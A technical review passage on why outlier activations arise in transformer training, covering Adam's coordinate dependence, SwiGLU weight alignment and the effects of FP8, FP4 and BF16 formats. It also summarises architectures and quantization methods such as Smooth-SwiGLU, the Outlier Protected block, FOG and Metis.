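#### Training with rotations

To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing back, so all layers computed in one set of coordinates while the stream carried information between them in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation.

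| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis at the layers' rotated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | No rotation |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Far above 3, as in the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

All three models reached the same loss to within noise after about a billion tokens. If training had needed outlier coordinates to cope with rounding, forcing it to use several unrelated sets of coordinates should have raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues take this as moderate evidence against the hypothesis.

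They consider the outliers' location in the shared-rotation model strong evidence. The layers' outputs add up in the residual stream, so rounding would erase a small feature there when it is added to a large one. Yet the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The outliers were also much weaker when each layer had its own coordinates, which suggests that many layers have to push the same coordinates in the same direction to produce them.

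The location of the outliers does not rule out every kind of rounding as their cause. The layers' inputs, weights and gradients are also rounded, and in the shared-rotation model this happens in the same coordinates as the outliers. Adam works in those coordinates too, so this experiment can't fully separate Adam's effect from that of rounding inside the layers. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam mainly because it was the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation. They did not consider their case conclusive and allowed for another, unidentified mechanism.

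### Adam and the choice of coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Rotating the coordinates rotates the gradient and the step together, so SGD takes the same step in either coordinate system. Adam scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its step depends on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). SGD changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 4. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, because it divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. In rotated coordinates, the same gradient could be (5, 0). Adam would then step along the gradient, which in the original coordinates is a change in the ratio 3 to 4. So if two networks compute the same function in different coordinates, Adam can change that function differently in each.

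Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured this effect separately from rounding error. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together doesn't change its scores. Singh made pairs of small transformers that differed only by such rotations and trained both on the same data in the same order. In other pairs, Singh perturbed one model's weights by about 0.0000001 to show how far tiny numerical errors alone would drive two copies apart.

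After one step with Adam, the rotated copies differed about 10,000 times as much as the slightly perturbed copies did. By the end of training, the products of the rotated copies' query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated copies differed only through rounding error throughout training. The test concerns coordinates inside attention heads, but the same argument applies to the residual stream.

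#### Changing only the optimizer

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether Adam causes outliers in the residual stream. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and changed the optimizer, the normalization and the attention softmax. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. The weights and activations stay in the usual coordinates.

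| Optimizer | Normalization weights | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | Modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Standard | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |

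SGD learns slowly, so the SGD models trained for eight times as many steps. A smaller comparison gave the same result when both optimizers trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories to the same loss. Kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near the Gaussian value with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps.

The OrthoAdam result is the strongest evidence against finite precision as the main cause of the outliers. OrthoAdam leaves the forward pass and the gradient calculation in the ordinary coordinates, so any rounding there still happens in those coordinates. It changes only the coordinates of Adam's running averages, yet the kurtosis falls from 140 to 3 with almost the same perplexity. Rounding in these runs evidently could not produce the outliers unless Adam also worked in the ordinary coordinates.

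The last two rows show that Adam is not the only possible cause. The modified softmax lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token. With the standard softmax, a head's weights must sum to 1, and the head often gives most of that weight to the first token when nothing else is relevant. Many of the remaining outliers occur at the first token. In a longer run, Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam with the standard softmax and found a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and 20 at later ones, compared with 515 and 142 for Adam.

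Giving each coordinate its own normalization weight also brought the outliers back. Elhage and colleagues had removed these weights and still found outliers, but Kaul and colleagues' result suggests that the weights can be enough to cause them. Most current language models have such weights, so switching optimizers might not remove their outliers.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They found outliers with every standard form of normalization they tried, including one with no learned weights. SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam in rotated coordinates chosen during training, greatly reduced them. In a 125-million-parameter model, kurtosis averaged 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP. (Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) The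 researchers attribute the outliers to an interaction between Adam's separate scaling of each weight and normalization at the start of each layer.

It is still unclear why Adam's scaling produces a few huge coordinates rather than some other coordinate-dependent pattern. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights were those that act on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given these weights unusually large updates. They did not explain why these particular weights received them.

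#### Does training benefit from the usual coordinates?

Two experiments seem to contradict Elhage and colleagues' earlier conclusion that transformers do not need a privileged basis to train well. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) describes a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model that learned significantly worse when Adam worked on a rotated version of its parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports similar damage in transformers, especially from rotating the value matrices in attention, but almost none in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

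The results are compatible because the rotations were different. Elhage and colleagues rotated activations as they entered and left a layer, while Adam still updated the layer's ordinary weights. The later experiments ran Adam in rotated weight coordinates, so each number it scaled combined many weights. Adam can therefore benefit from a network's usual weight coordinates even if the residual stream works equally well in any coordinates.

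### Do individual coordinates carry meaning?

Outliers make some coordinates larger than others, but a large coordinate doesn't necessarily represent anything in particular. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-3, to test whether individual coordinates have similar roles in separately trained models.

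One method runs two models on the same sentences and matches each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other. It then measures the correlation of these pairs on new sentences. If coordinates were arbitrary, rotating one model's activations would not change the average correlation. Correlation also ignores scale, so large values alone don't give a coordinate a high correlation.

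The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own coordinates scored higher in all 12 comparisons. de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched coordinates with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and with brain activity in people reading the same sentences. In all these tests, a rotation chosen to maximize the correlation gave even higher values, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the coordinates "partially canonical", meaning that each coordinate is more meaningful than a random direction but much less meaningful than the best directions.

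The effect develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The advantage of the models' own coordinates averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens. If FP8 changes this process, a comparison with BF16 that stops before then could easily miss the difference.

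The study did not compare number formats or optimizers, so it cannot identify the cause. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some residual-stream coordinates to take most of their input from a few neurons inside a layer. These neurons have a privileged basis because activation functions act on them one at a time, and the residual stream might partly inherit that basis.

### Does the conclusion carry over to FP8?

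The rotation experiments used formats with much smaller rounding errors than FP8, so their negative result may not hold for FP8. The argument below is an inference from how the formats work and from related experiments, not a finding about FP8-trained models.

A rough calculation suggests why the hypothesis failed for BF16 but could be more plausible for FP8. Suppose a feature of strength 256 spreads evenly over 1,280 coordinates, adding about 7.2 to each. BF16 values of this size are 1/32 apart, so the typical rounding error in each coordinate is about 0.009. If these errors are independent, a feature of strength 0.9 in another direction picks up an error of the same size, about 1% of its strength. E4M3 values are 1/2 apart, which raises the error to about 0.14, or 16% of the weaker feature's strength.

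If the large feature instead has its own coordinate, almost all of the rounding error stays in that coordinate. The small feature then loses well under 1% of its strength, even in E4M3. An outlier coordinate would therefore protect small features far more in FP8 than in BF16, and rotating the trained model might raise its loss.

Training would not necessarily find this potential benefit, because backpropagation would give no direct signal to exploit the rounding, as with underflow in OpenAI's linear network. Rounding errors still affect the loss, however.

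#### What 4-bit experiments suggest

Researchers have measured how rotations change rounding errors in 4-bit formats, though not for the whole residual stream during training. *FLAMIA* (2026) applies a Hadamard rotation to the queries and keys in attention, which would leave the attention scores unchanged in exact arithmetic. In a test with outliers in the keys, the rotation reduced the accuracy of the attention output, measured by cosine similarity, from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4. It raised accuracy from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4, where each group of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale factor.

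NVFP4's smaller blocks and more precise scale factors already limit the damage from an outlier, while a rotation spreads the outlier over many coordinates. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) shows that rotations can also cause problems in MXFP4. A rotation that mixes all the coordinates raises the scale of blocks that previously had no outlier, so the paper recommends rotating each block separately.

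The same difference appears in finished models. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested several rotations in post-training quantization. With simple rounding, the rotations slightly improved accuracy in MXFP4 and slightly reduced it in NVFP4. With a more careful rounding method, Llama-3-8B in NVFP4 averaged 71.2% on five tasks without a rotation and 70.6% with a Hadamard rotation. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit of a rotation depends on both the spacing of the format's values and the precision of its scale factors.

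These results show that rotation invariance can fail in 4-bit arithmetic, and that rounding does not always favour outlier coordinates, because some formats work better when a rotation spreads the outliers out. But the effect on learning may be small. When *FLAMIA* compared training runs with and without the rotation, the difference was within run-to-run noise in both formats.

#### Neighbouring coordinates

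When a block of coordinates shares one scale factor, the order of the coordinates matters because it determines which ones share a scale factor with an outlier. Order does not matter in BF16, where each number has its own exponent, and Singh notes that reordering the coordinates does not affect Adam either.

In FP8, an ordinary outlier hardly affects the other values in its block, because E4M3 keeps its full relative precision for numbers down to about 1/28,000 of the largest one. But in NVFP4, any value less than about 1/24 the size of the outlier in its block rounds to zero.

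If training adapts to this, outliers might collect in the same blocks, where they do less damage to small values. Neither Adam nor BF16 rounding would explain this pattern, so it would be fairly clear evidence that the number format had shaped the coordinates. The pattern is more likely in 4-bit training than in FP8.

#### Evidence from FP8-trained models

Whether an FP8-trained model develops outliers seems to depend on how it is built and trained. *μnit Scaling* (2025) compares FP8-trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At every size, the standard models had outliers in the inputs to their attention and feedforward blocks, but models that scaled their weights and layers differently had none there. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, redesigned the architecture and used FP8 even for the attention scores. The kurtosis of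 some activations was orders of magnitude lower than in a conventional model.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that outliers moved between coordinates early in NVFP4 training and later settled in a small, fixed group. Fixed outlier coordinates also occur in models trained with wider formats, so this result does not show that NVFP4 caused them.

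None of these studies separates the effects of rounding from those of the optimizer. A shared-rotation experiment would not either, because FP8 rounding happens at the layers' inputs, in the same coordinates that Adam uses. A better test would be to train matched BF16 and FP8 models with OrthoAdam, the modified softmax and a single normalization weight, the combination Kaul and colleagues used to reach a kurtosis of 3. If outliers appeared only in the FP8 models, rounding would be the likely cause.

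## Outlier activations and the formats that must hold them

Outlier activations can make FP8 training fail, whatever their cause. Developers prevent this by scaling the numbers differently or by changing the activation function, normalization or optimizer. Some of these changes affect what a network learns, so an FP8 model may differ internally from an ordinary BF16 model for reasons other than rounding.

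### How SwiGLU creates outliers late in training

Llama and many other language models use the SwiGLU activation function in their feedforward blocks. Each SwiGLU neuron has two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies their responses to the input x:

output = (x · w₁) × (x · w₂) × σ(x · w₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

SwiGLU multiplies x · w₁, x · w₂ and sigmoid(x · w₂). The sigmoid is close to 1 when x · w₂ is large and positive, so the output can grow with the square of the input. ReLU and GeLU, two older activation functions, grow at most in proportion to their input. If x · w₁ and x · w₂ are both 10, SwiGLU's output is about 100, and doubling the input raises it to about 400.

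Few inputs give a large response to both w₁ and w₂ when the two vectors point in unrelated directions, but if they point in the same direction, any input that gives a large response to one also gives a large response to the other. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* that the two vectors can align during long training runs and that the resulting outliers make FP8 training diverge.

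#### Why the two vectors align

Their explanation starts from ℓ2 regularization, which adds a penalty of (μ/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) to the loss and so favours small weights. At a point where training settles, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. For w₁, this means

μ w₁ = −Σ δₙ σ(xₙ · w₂) (xₙ · w₂) xₙ,

where the sum runs over the training examples and δₙ is the derivative of example n's loss with respect to the neuron's output. The equation for w₂ has the same form, with (xₙ · w₁) in place of the factor (xₙ · w₂), plus a term that contains the slope of σ. This slope is tiny when xₙ · w₂ is far from zero. Without that term, the equations become

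w₁ = A w₂ and w₂ = A w₁, with A = −(1/μ) Σ δₙ σ(xₙ · w₂) xₙ xₙᵀ.

Multiplying either vector by A twice therefore gives the same vector back. Fishman and colleagues conclude that w₁ must equal w₂ or −w₂.

That last step of their proof has an exception they overlook. Suppose A swaps the two coordinates of a two-dimensional vector. Then w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. The algebra shows how alignment can arise but not that it must, so the evidence for it comes mainly from measurements.

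The measurements come from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one neuron that produced outliers, the correlation between the two weight vectors was low at first and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion training tokens. Both vectors also grew longer, which raised the output further. In another neuron, the vectors came to point in nearly opposite directions, as the theory allows.

The derivation does not involve rounding, so if it is right, the same alignment should occur in BF16 training, where the format can hold very large and very small activations together. On this account, FP8 handles the outliers poorly but does not create them.

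#### When FP8 training diverged

The FP8 run matched the BF16 run until about 200 billion tokens, when its loss rose sharply and did not recover. Peng and colleagues had trained in FP8 for at most 100 billion tokens, too few to reveal the problem.

Fishman and colleagues used scale factors estimated from earlier steps, which are too large when an activation suddenly grows. Late in training, the largest activations in some layers jumped unpredictably from one step to the next. When they kept only the SwiGLU outputs in BF16 and left the other linear-layer inputs in FP8, training no longer diverged, so the failure came from rounding those outputs to FP8. A recipe with separate scale factors for small blocks might not fail, because an outlier would harm fewer values.

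#### Smooth-SwiGLU

Keeping the SwiGLU outputs in BF16 gives up some of the speed of FP8. Smooth-SwiGLU instead gives each neuron i its own scale factor sᵢ, based on its largest output:

output = (1/sᵢ) × Q(sᵢ × SwiGLUᵢ(x)),

where Q rounds to FP8. A neuron with extreme outputs then no longer determines the scale for its neighbours. After training, developers can absorb the scale factors into the weights before and after the activation function, so they add no cost when the model runs.

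In exact arithmetic, Smooth-SwiGLU's scale factors cancel and the network computes the same function, so the method leaves the outliers in place and only changes how the format stores them. It may still affect training in practice. A 700-million-parameter Llama model trained in BF16 also had a smoother and lower loss curve with it, especially at high learning rates, a difference not expected from cancellation alone.

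Fishman and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2 trillion tokens and compared three versions:

| Version | Average accuracy on four tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Speed-up over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.0% | 5.59 | – |
| FP8, SwiGLU outputs in BF16 | 57.8% | 5.56 | 27% |
| FP8, Smooth-SwiGLU | 58.4% | 5.55 | 34% |

The Smooth-SwiGLU model also stored both of Adam's running averages in FP8. Peng and colleagues had seen training diverge when they stored the average of squared gradients in FP8, but the wider range of E5M2 prevented this. The three versions perform almost equally well. They would make a good test of whether FP8 changes internal representations because they share an architecture, but the published comparison covers only predictions and benchmark scores.

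### FP16 and BF16 training compared

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested whether the training format changes a model's weights and activations. They trained 6-billion-parameter language models in FP16 and BF16, with the same architecture and FP32 master weights. After up to 75,000 steps, they rounded the weights and activations to int8 and measured how much performance fell on eight tasks.

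Before this rounding, the models performed about equally well. Afterwards, those trained in FP16 lost more. The gap appeared early and the damage grew as training continued. The models also differed internally. The following ratios come from the input to the attention block in one of the layers:

| Measurement | FP16-trained model relative to BF16-trained model |
|---|---|
| Error from rounding the activations to int8 | 6.9 times |
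| Spread of the layer-normalization weights | 2 times |
| Operator norm of the attention weights | 4 times |

A weight matrix with a larger operator norm can amplify errors in its input more strongly. Normalization weights that are more spread out can enlarge some coordinates much more than others. The first ratio is harder to interpret because the FP16 model's activations were also more spread out in general, and the absolute rounding error rises when all the activations are larger, even without outliers.

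Ahmadian and colleagues found no outliers in any version of their models under the definition proposed by Dettmers and colleagues, which requires a coordinate to exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens. Looser definitions did not clearly predict the damage from rounding. The results from Ahmadian and colleagues' models therefore concern broader weight and activation distributions more than a few extreme coordinates.

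#### Range, precision and weight decay

FP16 is more precise than BF16, but Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to its narrower range, which makes small numbers more likely to underflow. They did not test this explanation by varying range and precision separately. The FP16 runs also converged only when layer normalization used FP32 arithmetic, so the two sets of runs may have differed in more than the main number format.

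Weight decay also affected how much performance fell after int8 rounding, so the effect of the format depends on the rest of the training recipe. In BF16 models, the drop was 1.36% when weight decay was 0.001 but only 0.09% when it was 0.1. Combining FP16 with a fairly low weight decay of 0.01 led to a larger drop of 1.73%.

In the SwiGLU theory, too, stronger regularization limits the damage. Even a weak penalty can align the two vectors, and the weaker it is, the longer they can grow, which makes the outliers worse. However, the two papers study different components, and the 6-billion-parameter models used GeLU rather than SwiGLU.

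#### Does the finding extend to other models?

Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that the training format may explain why BLOOM, a large open model trained in BF16, tolerates int8 rounding better than OPT, which Meta trained in FP16. The two models also differ in data and architecture, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the controlled runs. The normalization weights also don't follow the expected pattern. They varied five times as much in BLOOM as in the researchers' own model, and in OPT they were all 1.

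Later experiments show that FP16 training does not always produce a model that degrades badly when quantized. He and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter OPT models in a mixture of FP16 and FP32, then rounded the weights and activations to int8. Perplexity rose by anywhere from 0.16 to more than 40, depending on the architecture and optimizer. The training format was the same throughout, so it cannot explain this variation.

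The scale factors in FP8 recipes also reduce the underflow that Ahmadian and colleagues suspect occurs in FP16. Their experiment is good evidence that a training format can change the weights without changing benchmark scores much, but it doesn't show how FP8 would change the weights.

### Training choices that reduce outliers

Developers can also prevent outliers from forming instead of accommodating them. This can change the learned activations far more than a scale factor does.

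#### The Outlier Protected block

He et al. designed the Outlier Protected block, a transformer layer without the usual normalization before the attention and feedforward blocks. Removing normalization alone would make training unstable, so their design also shrinks the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys in attention. Normalizing the queries and keys prevents attention from concentrating on a single token.

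They combined it with SOAP, the optimizer that applies Adam in rotated coordinates. The table shows the OPT models before and after rounding to int8. "Pre-LN" is the standard design, with normalization before each block. "Tuned Adam" uses a higher learning rate and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). The SOAP runs use the same settings.

| Layer design | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity in int8 |
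|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| Pre-LN | Tuned Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| Pre-LN | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |
| Outlier Protected | Tuned Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 ± 0.01 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 ± 0.01 |

He et al. highlight a drop in int8 perplexity from 63.4 to 14.87, but the two models differ in layer design, optimizer, learning rate and dropout. The tuned models allow a fairer comparison, and they show that changing either the optimizer or the layer design prevents most of the damage from int8 quantization. Changing only the optimizer reduces int8 perplexity from 59.0 to 16.43, and changing only the layer design reduces it to 15.60.

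Average kurtosis is only a rough guide to this damage. In the same experiments, a model with gated attention had a kurtosis of 28.8 and an int8 perplexity of 17.04. The default Pre-LN model had slightly lower kurtosis but far higher int8 perplexity.

The new layer design also works in larger models. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard design but stayed below 10 with the Outlier Protected one. The two models had about the same loss.

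#### Similar tokens and large coordinates

A network with fewer outliers may also represent tokens differently. He and colleagues show this with an identity for the activations of n tokens in d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared value is 1. With their version of kurtosis, K, it is

n² d K + C = T,

where T is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. C measures in a similar way how much the different coordinates vary together across tokens.

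If all the tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, T is nd². If they all have the same vector, T is n times as large. So when a layer represents many tokens in nearly the same way, either K or C must be large. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar token vectors, with an average similarity above 0.8.

The identity does not make outliers inevitable, because C can grow instead of K. Rotating the activations leaves T unchanged but can move the excess from K to C. This fits the evidence that the optimizer's coordinates affect whether outliers form. It also means that a network with low kurtosis may still distinguish its tokens poorly.

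#### Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam

The modified softmax of Kaul and colleagues, called softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(xⱼ)),

where the xⱼ are the attention scores. If all the scores are very negative, all the weights are close to zero.

Kaul and colleagues trained models with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, then rounded them in two ways. The 8-bit method rounded weights and activations with one scale factor per tensor, and the 4-bit method rounded only the weights.

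| Model | Training method | Kurtosis at first token | Original perplexity | 8-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.4 billion | Standard | 1,656.5 | 13.44 | 45.05 | 3,577.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.4 billion | Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | 3.1 | 13.33 | 13.45 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130 million | Standard | 435.0 | 17.39 | 43.61 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2, 130 million | Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 17.31 | 20.85 | 19.7 |

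The Llama model still lost noticeably more in 8 bits than the larger GPT-2 model, although both had a kurtosis close to 3. A GPT-2 model of the same size as Llama lost only 0.43, despite a higher kurtosis of 10.1. One possible reason is that Llama uses SwiGLU. The kurtosis figures describe the residual stream, so they would not reflect outliers that SwiGLU produces inside the feedforward blocks. Kaul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

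Softmax-1 also changes the model's attention patterns. In the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model, the first token received the most attention in 65% of the pairs of tokens and attention heads examined, compared with 3.3% in the modified model. A comparison of the modified model in FP8 with a standard model in BF16 would therefore show very different attention patterns even if rounding had no effect on them.

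Fishman and colleagues describe outliers as crucial for performance, citing earlier work on models that had already been trained. The low-outlier models suggest the narrower conclusion that a model trained with outliers may depend on them, so deleting them afterwards can do harm, but another model can reach the same perplexity without developing them.

### Architectures built for FP8

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also wanted to use FP8 to calculate attention scores and the products of attention weights and values. With these calculations in FP8, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 with Smooth-SwiGLU and the Outlier Protected design all diverged within 20 billion tokens.

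The researchers traced the failure of the Outlier Protected design by changing one part at a time. Its normalization of queries and keys includes learned weights, which grew out of control during FP8 training. Developers usually exempt such weights from weight decay, and penalizing their size delayed the failure. Fixing them at a constant value kept training stable until the learning rate began to fall, at around 42 billion tokens, when the model diverged. Training succeeded once the researchers also normalized each block's output before adding it to the residual stream.

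The result is a family of architectures called FOG. The runaway weights suggest that FP8 may change how training affects particular parameters. To show how much of the weights' growth came from the format, researchers would need a BF16 run of the same design with the same measurements.

Larger Llama 3 models diverged after more tokens. The 390-million-parameter model diverged after 0.7 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 1.1 billion and the 8-billion-parameter model after 6.6 billion. These runs do not establish that size itself delays divergence, because the larger models also had lower learning rates and bigger batches, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged in slightly fewer training steps than the smallest.

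#### Is SwiGLU the whole explanation?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues doubt that SwiGLU's quadratic growth fully explains the late divergence that Fishman and colleagues observed. One of their models, FOG-max, uses xIELU, an activation function that also grows quadratically, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version trained smoothly in FP8 for 420 billion tokens, about twice as long as the Llama 2 run that diverged.

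This result shows that quadratic growth alone does not make FP8 training fail, but it is compatible with the SwiGLU account, in which the neuron's input must also become large. FOG's normalization may keep that input small enough that the activation function does no harm. xIELU also takes a single input, so it has no second weight vector that could gradually align with the first.

#### Separating the format from the architecture

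Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the FOG models in both BF16 and FP8, so the formats can be compared on the same architecture. The figures are average percentage scores across nine benchmarks, and the FP8 runs also use FP8 for attention.

| Architecture | 390 million, BF16 | 390 million, FP8 | 1.5 billion, BF16 | 1.5 billion, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 39.8 | Diverged | 46.1 | Diverged |
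| FOG-max | 41.2 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| FOG-opt | 40.9 | 40.4 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| FOG-flash | 40.5 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 44.9 |

Comparing Llama in BF16 with FOG-max in FP8 would mix the effects of architecture and number format. At the smaller size, the FP8 model scores 1.0 point higher because the new architecture adds 1.4 points and FP8 subtracts 0.4. At the larger size, the architecture makes almost no difference and the FP8 version scores 1.1 points higher. FP8 lowered all three scores at the smaller size but raised two of the three at the larger one, so the format had no consistent effect.

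The effects of FP8 and the architecture cannot be separated in the same way for outliers, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare FOG-max with a conventional model that uses a gated activation function and normalization before each block. The architecture very likely accounts for most of FOG-max's lower kurtosis, since the Outlier Protected design on which FOG builds has a similar effect without FP8. Detecting any smaller effect of FP8 would require a comparison with the kurtosis of FOG-max in BF16.

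Kurtosis can still be an early sign of divergence within a single run. In one FP8 run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth after about 3 billion tokens. The gradients did not spike consistently until 12 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at around 15 billion.

An average over a whole tensor can hide outliers within individual blocks. In NVFP4 training, Dong and colleagues found heavy tails within blocks even when the kurtosis of the whole tensor was moderate. These local outliers determine which small values are rounded to zero.

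## Low precision and the spectrum of weights and activations

A matrix of weights or activations has strong and weak directions that, unlike kurtosis and outlier counts, do not depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its vectors. Several researchers argue that rounding mainly damages the weak directions. If rare features occupy weak directions, a network trained at low precision might lose those features or never learn them. Nearly all the evidence comes from 4-bit formats, and most of it from software that simulates NVFP4 on hardware with wider formats.

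### Singular values and stable rank

Any matrix A is a sum of simple pieces,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so do the vectors u₁, u₂, …. The matrix maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, so the singular value σᵢ is the factor by which it scales inputs in the direction vᵢ. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum, and the largest is its operator norm. Rotating the coordinates changes the vectors but not the singular values.

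Stable rank summarizes how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over these directions:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. A matrix with singular values 100, 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 10,101 / 10,000, or about 1.01. Deleting its weakest direction would lower that by only 0.0001, so stable rank is a poor measure of damage to weak directions.

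### Why rounding should harm weak directions most

Rounding replaces A with A + E, where E is the matrix of rounding errors. A standard theorem limits how far any singular value can move:

|new σᵢ − old σᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖,

where ‖E‖ is the operator norm of the error. The limit is the same for every direction, so it is a larger fraction of a small singular value. If the singular values are 100, 10 and 1 and ‖E‖ is 0.5, they can change by at most 0.5%, 5% and 50%.

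These are worst cases, and they concern only the singular values. The singular directions can change too, especially when two singular values are close. With values of 1.0 and 1.1, an error of 0.5 could thoroughly mix the two directions.

Measurements on rounded matrices agree with the basic argument. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to simulated NVFP4. In most layers, the relative error of a singular value was roughly proportional to 1/σᵢ. The fit was very close in some deep layers (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) but poor in the first (0.42). In *Metis*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in a weight matrix from a 1-billion-parameter GPT-2 model rounded to MXFP4. Singular vectors with small singular values also rotated more than those with large ones.

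In both tests, the researchers rounded a given matrix once. During training, the master weights keep the unrounded values and later updates can compensate for rounding errors, so the lasting effect could be much smaller than in these tests.

### Metis: storing the strong directions separately

Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of 4-bit training to a few dominant directions. They examined the last feedforward block of four released models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. The curve of singular values, sorted by size, bent most sharply after the first 1.9% to 2.4%. They report that these few directions account for most of the weight matrix's strength, although we can't tell how much from the position of the bend alone. In their 1-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, a few singular values also dominated the activations and gradients.

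The dominance of the strongest directions grew during training in both the GPT-2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. To explain this, Yang and colleagues used the fact that a plain gradient step with learning rate η and gradient G changes σᵢ by about −η uᵢᵀGvᵢ. The absolute size of uᵢᵀGvᵢ was largest for the strongest directions. This shows that these directions change most, but not that they grow, because the absolute value omits the sign.

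Strong directions can erase weaker ones during quantization because they set the scale factors. Suppose the dominant direction contributes 10 to every number in a block, and all the other directions together add 0.3 to some numbers and subtract 0.3 from others, so the block contains 10.3 and 9.7. NVFP4 scales 10.3 to 6 and 9.7 to 5.65, which also rounds to 6. All the numbers then come out as 10.3, and the contribution of the other directions is lost. If the software stores the shared 10 separately, the remaining 0.3 and −0.3 get their own scale factor and are preserved.

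Metis does this for whole matrices. It splits the weights into

W = U S Vᵀ + R,

where U, S and V describe the strongest 1.5% of the directions and R is the remainder. It rounds U, V and R separately, so the large numbers in S no longer set the scale for the small ones in R. It splits activations and gradients in the same way. Finding the strong directions of a full batch at every step would be slow, so Metis estimates them from a small sample of the sequences.

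Yang and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with the weights, activations and gradients in simulated NVFP4. Their plain NVFP4 setup includes stochastic rounding.

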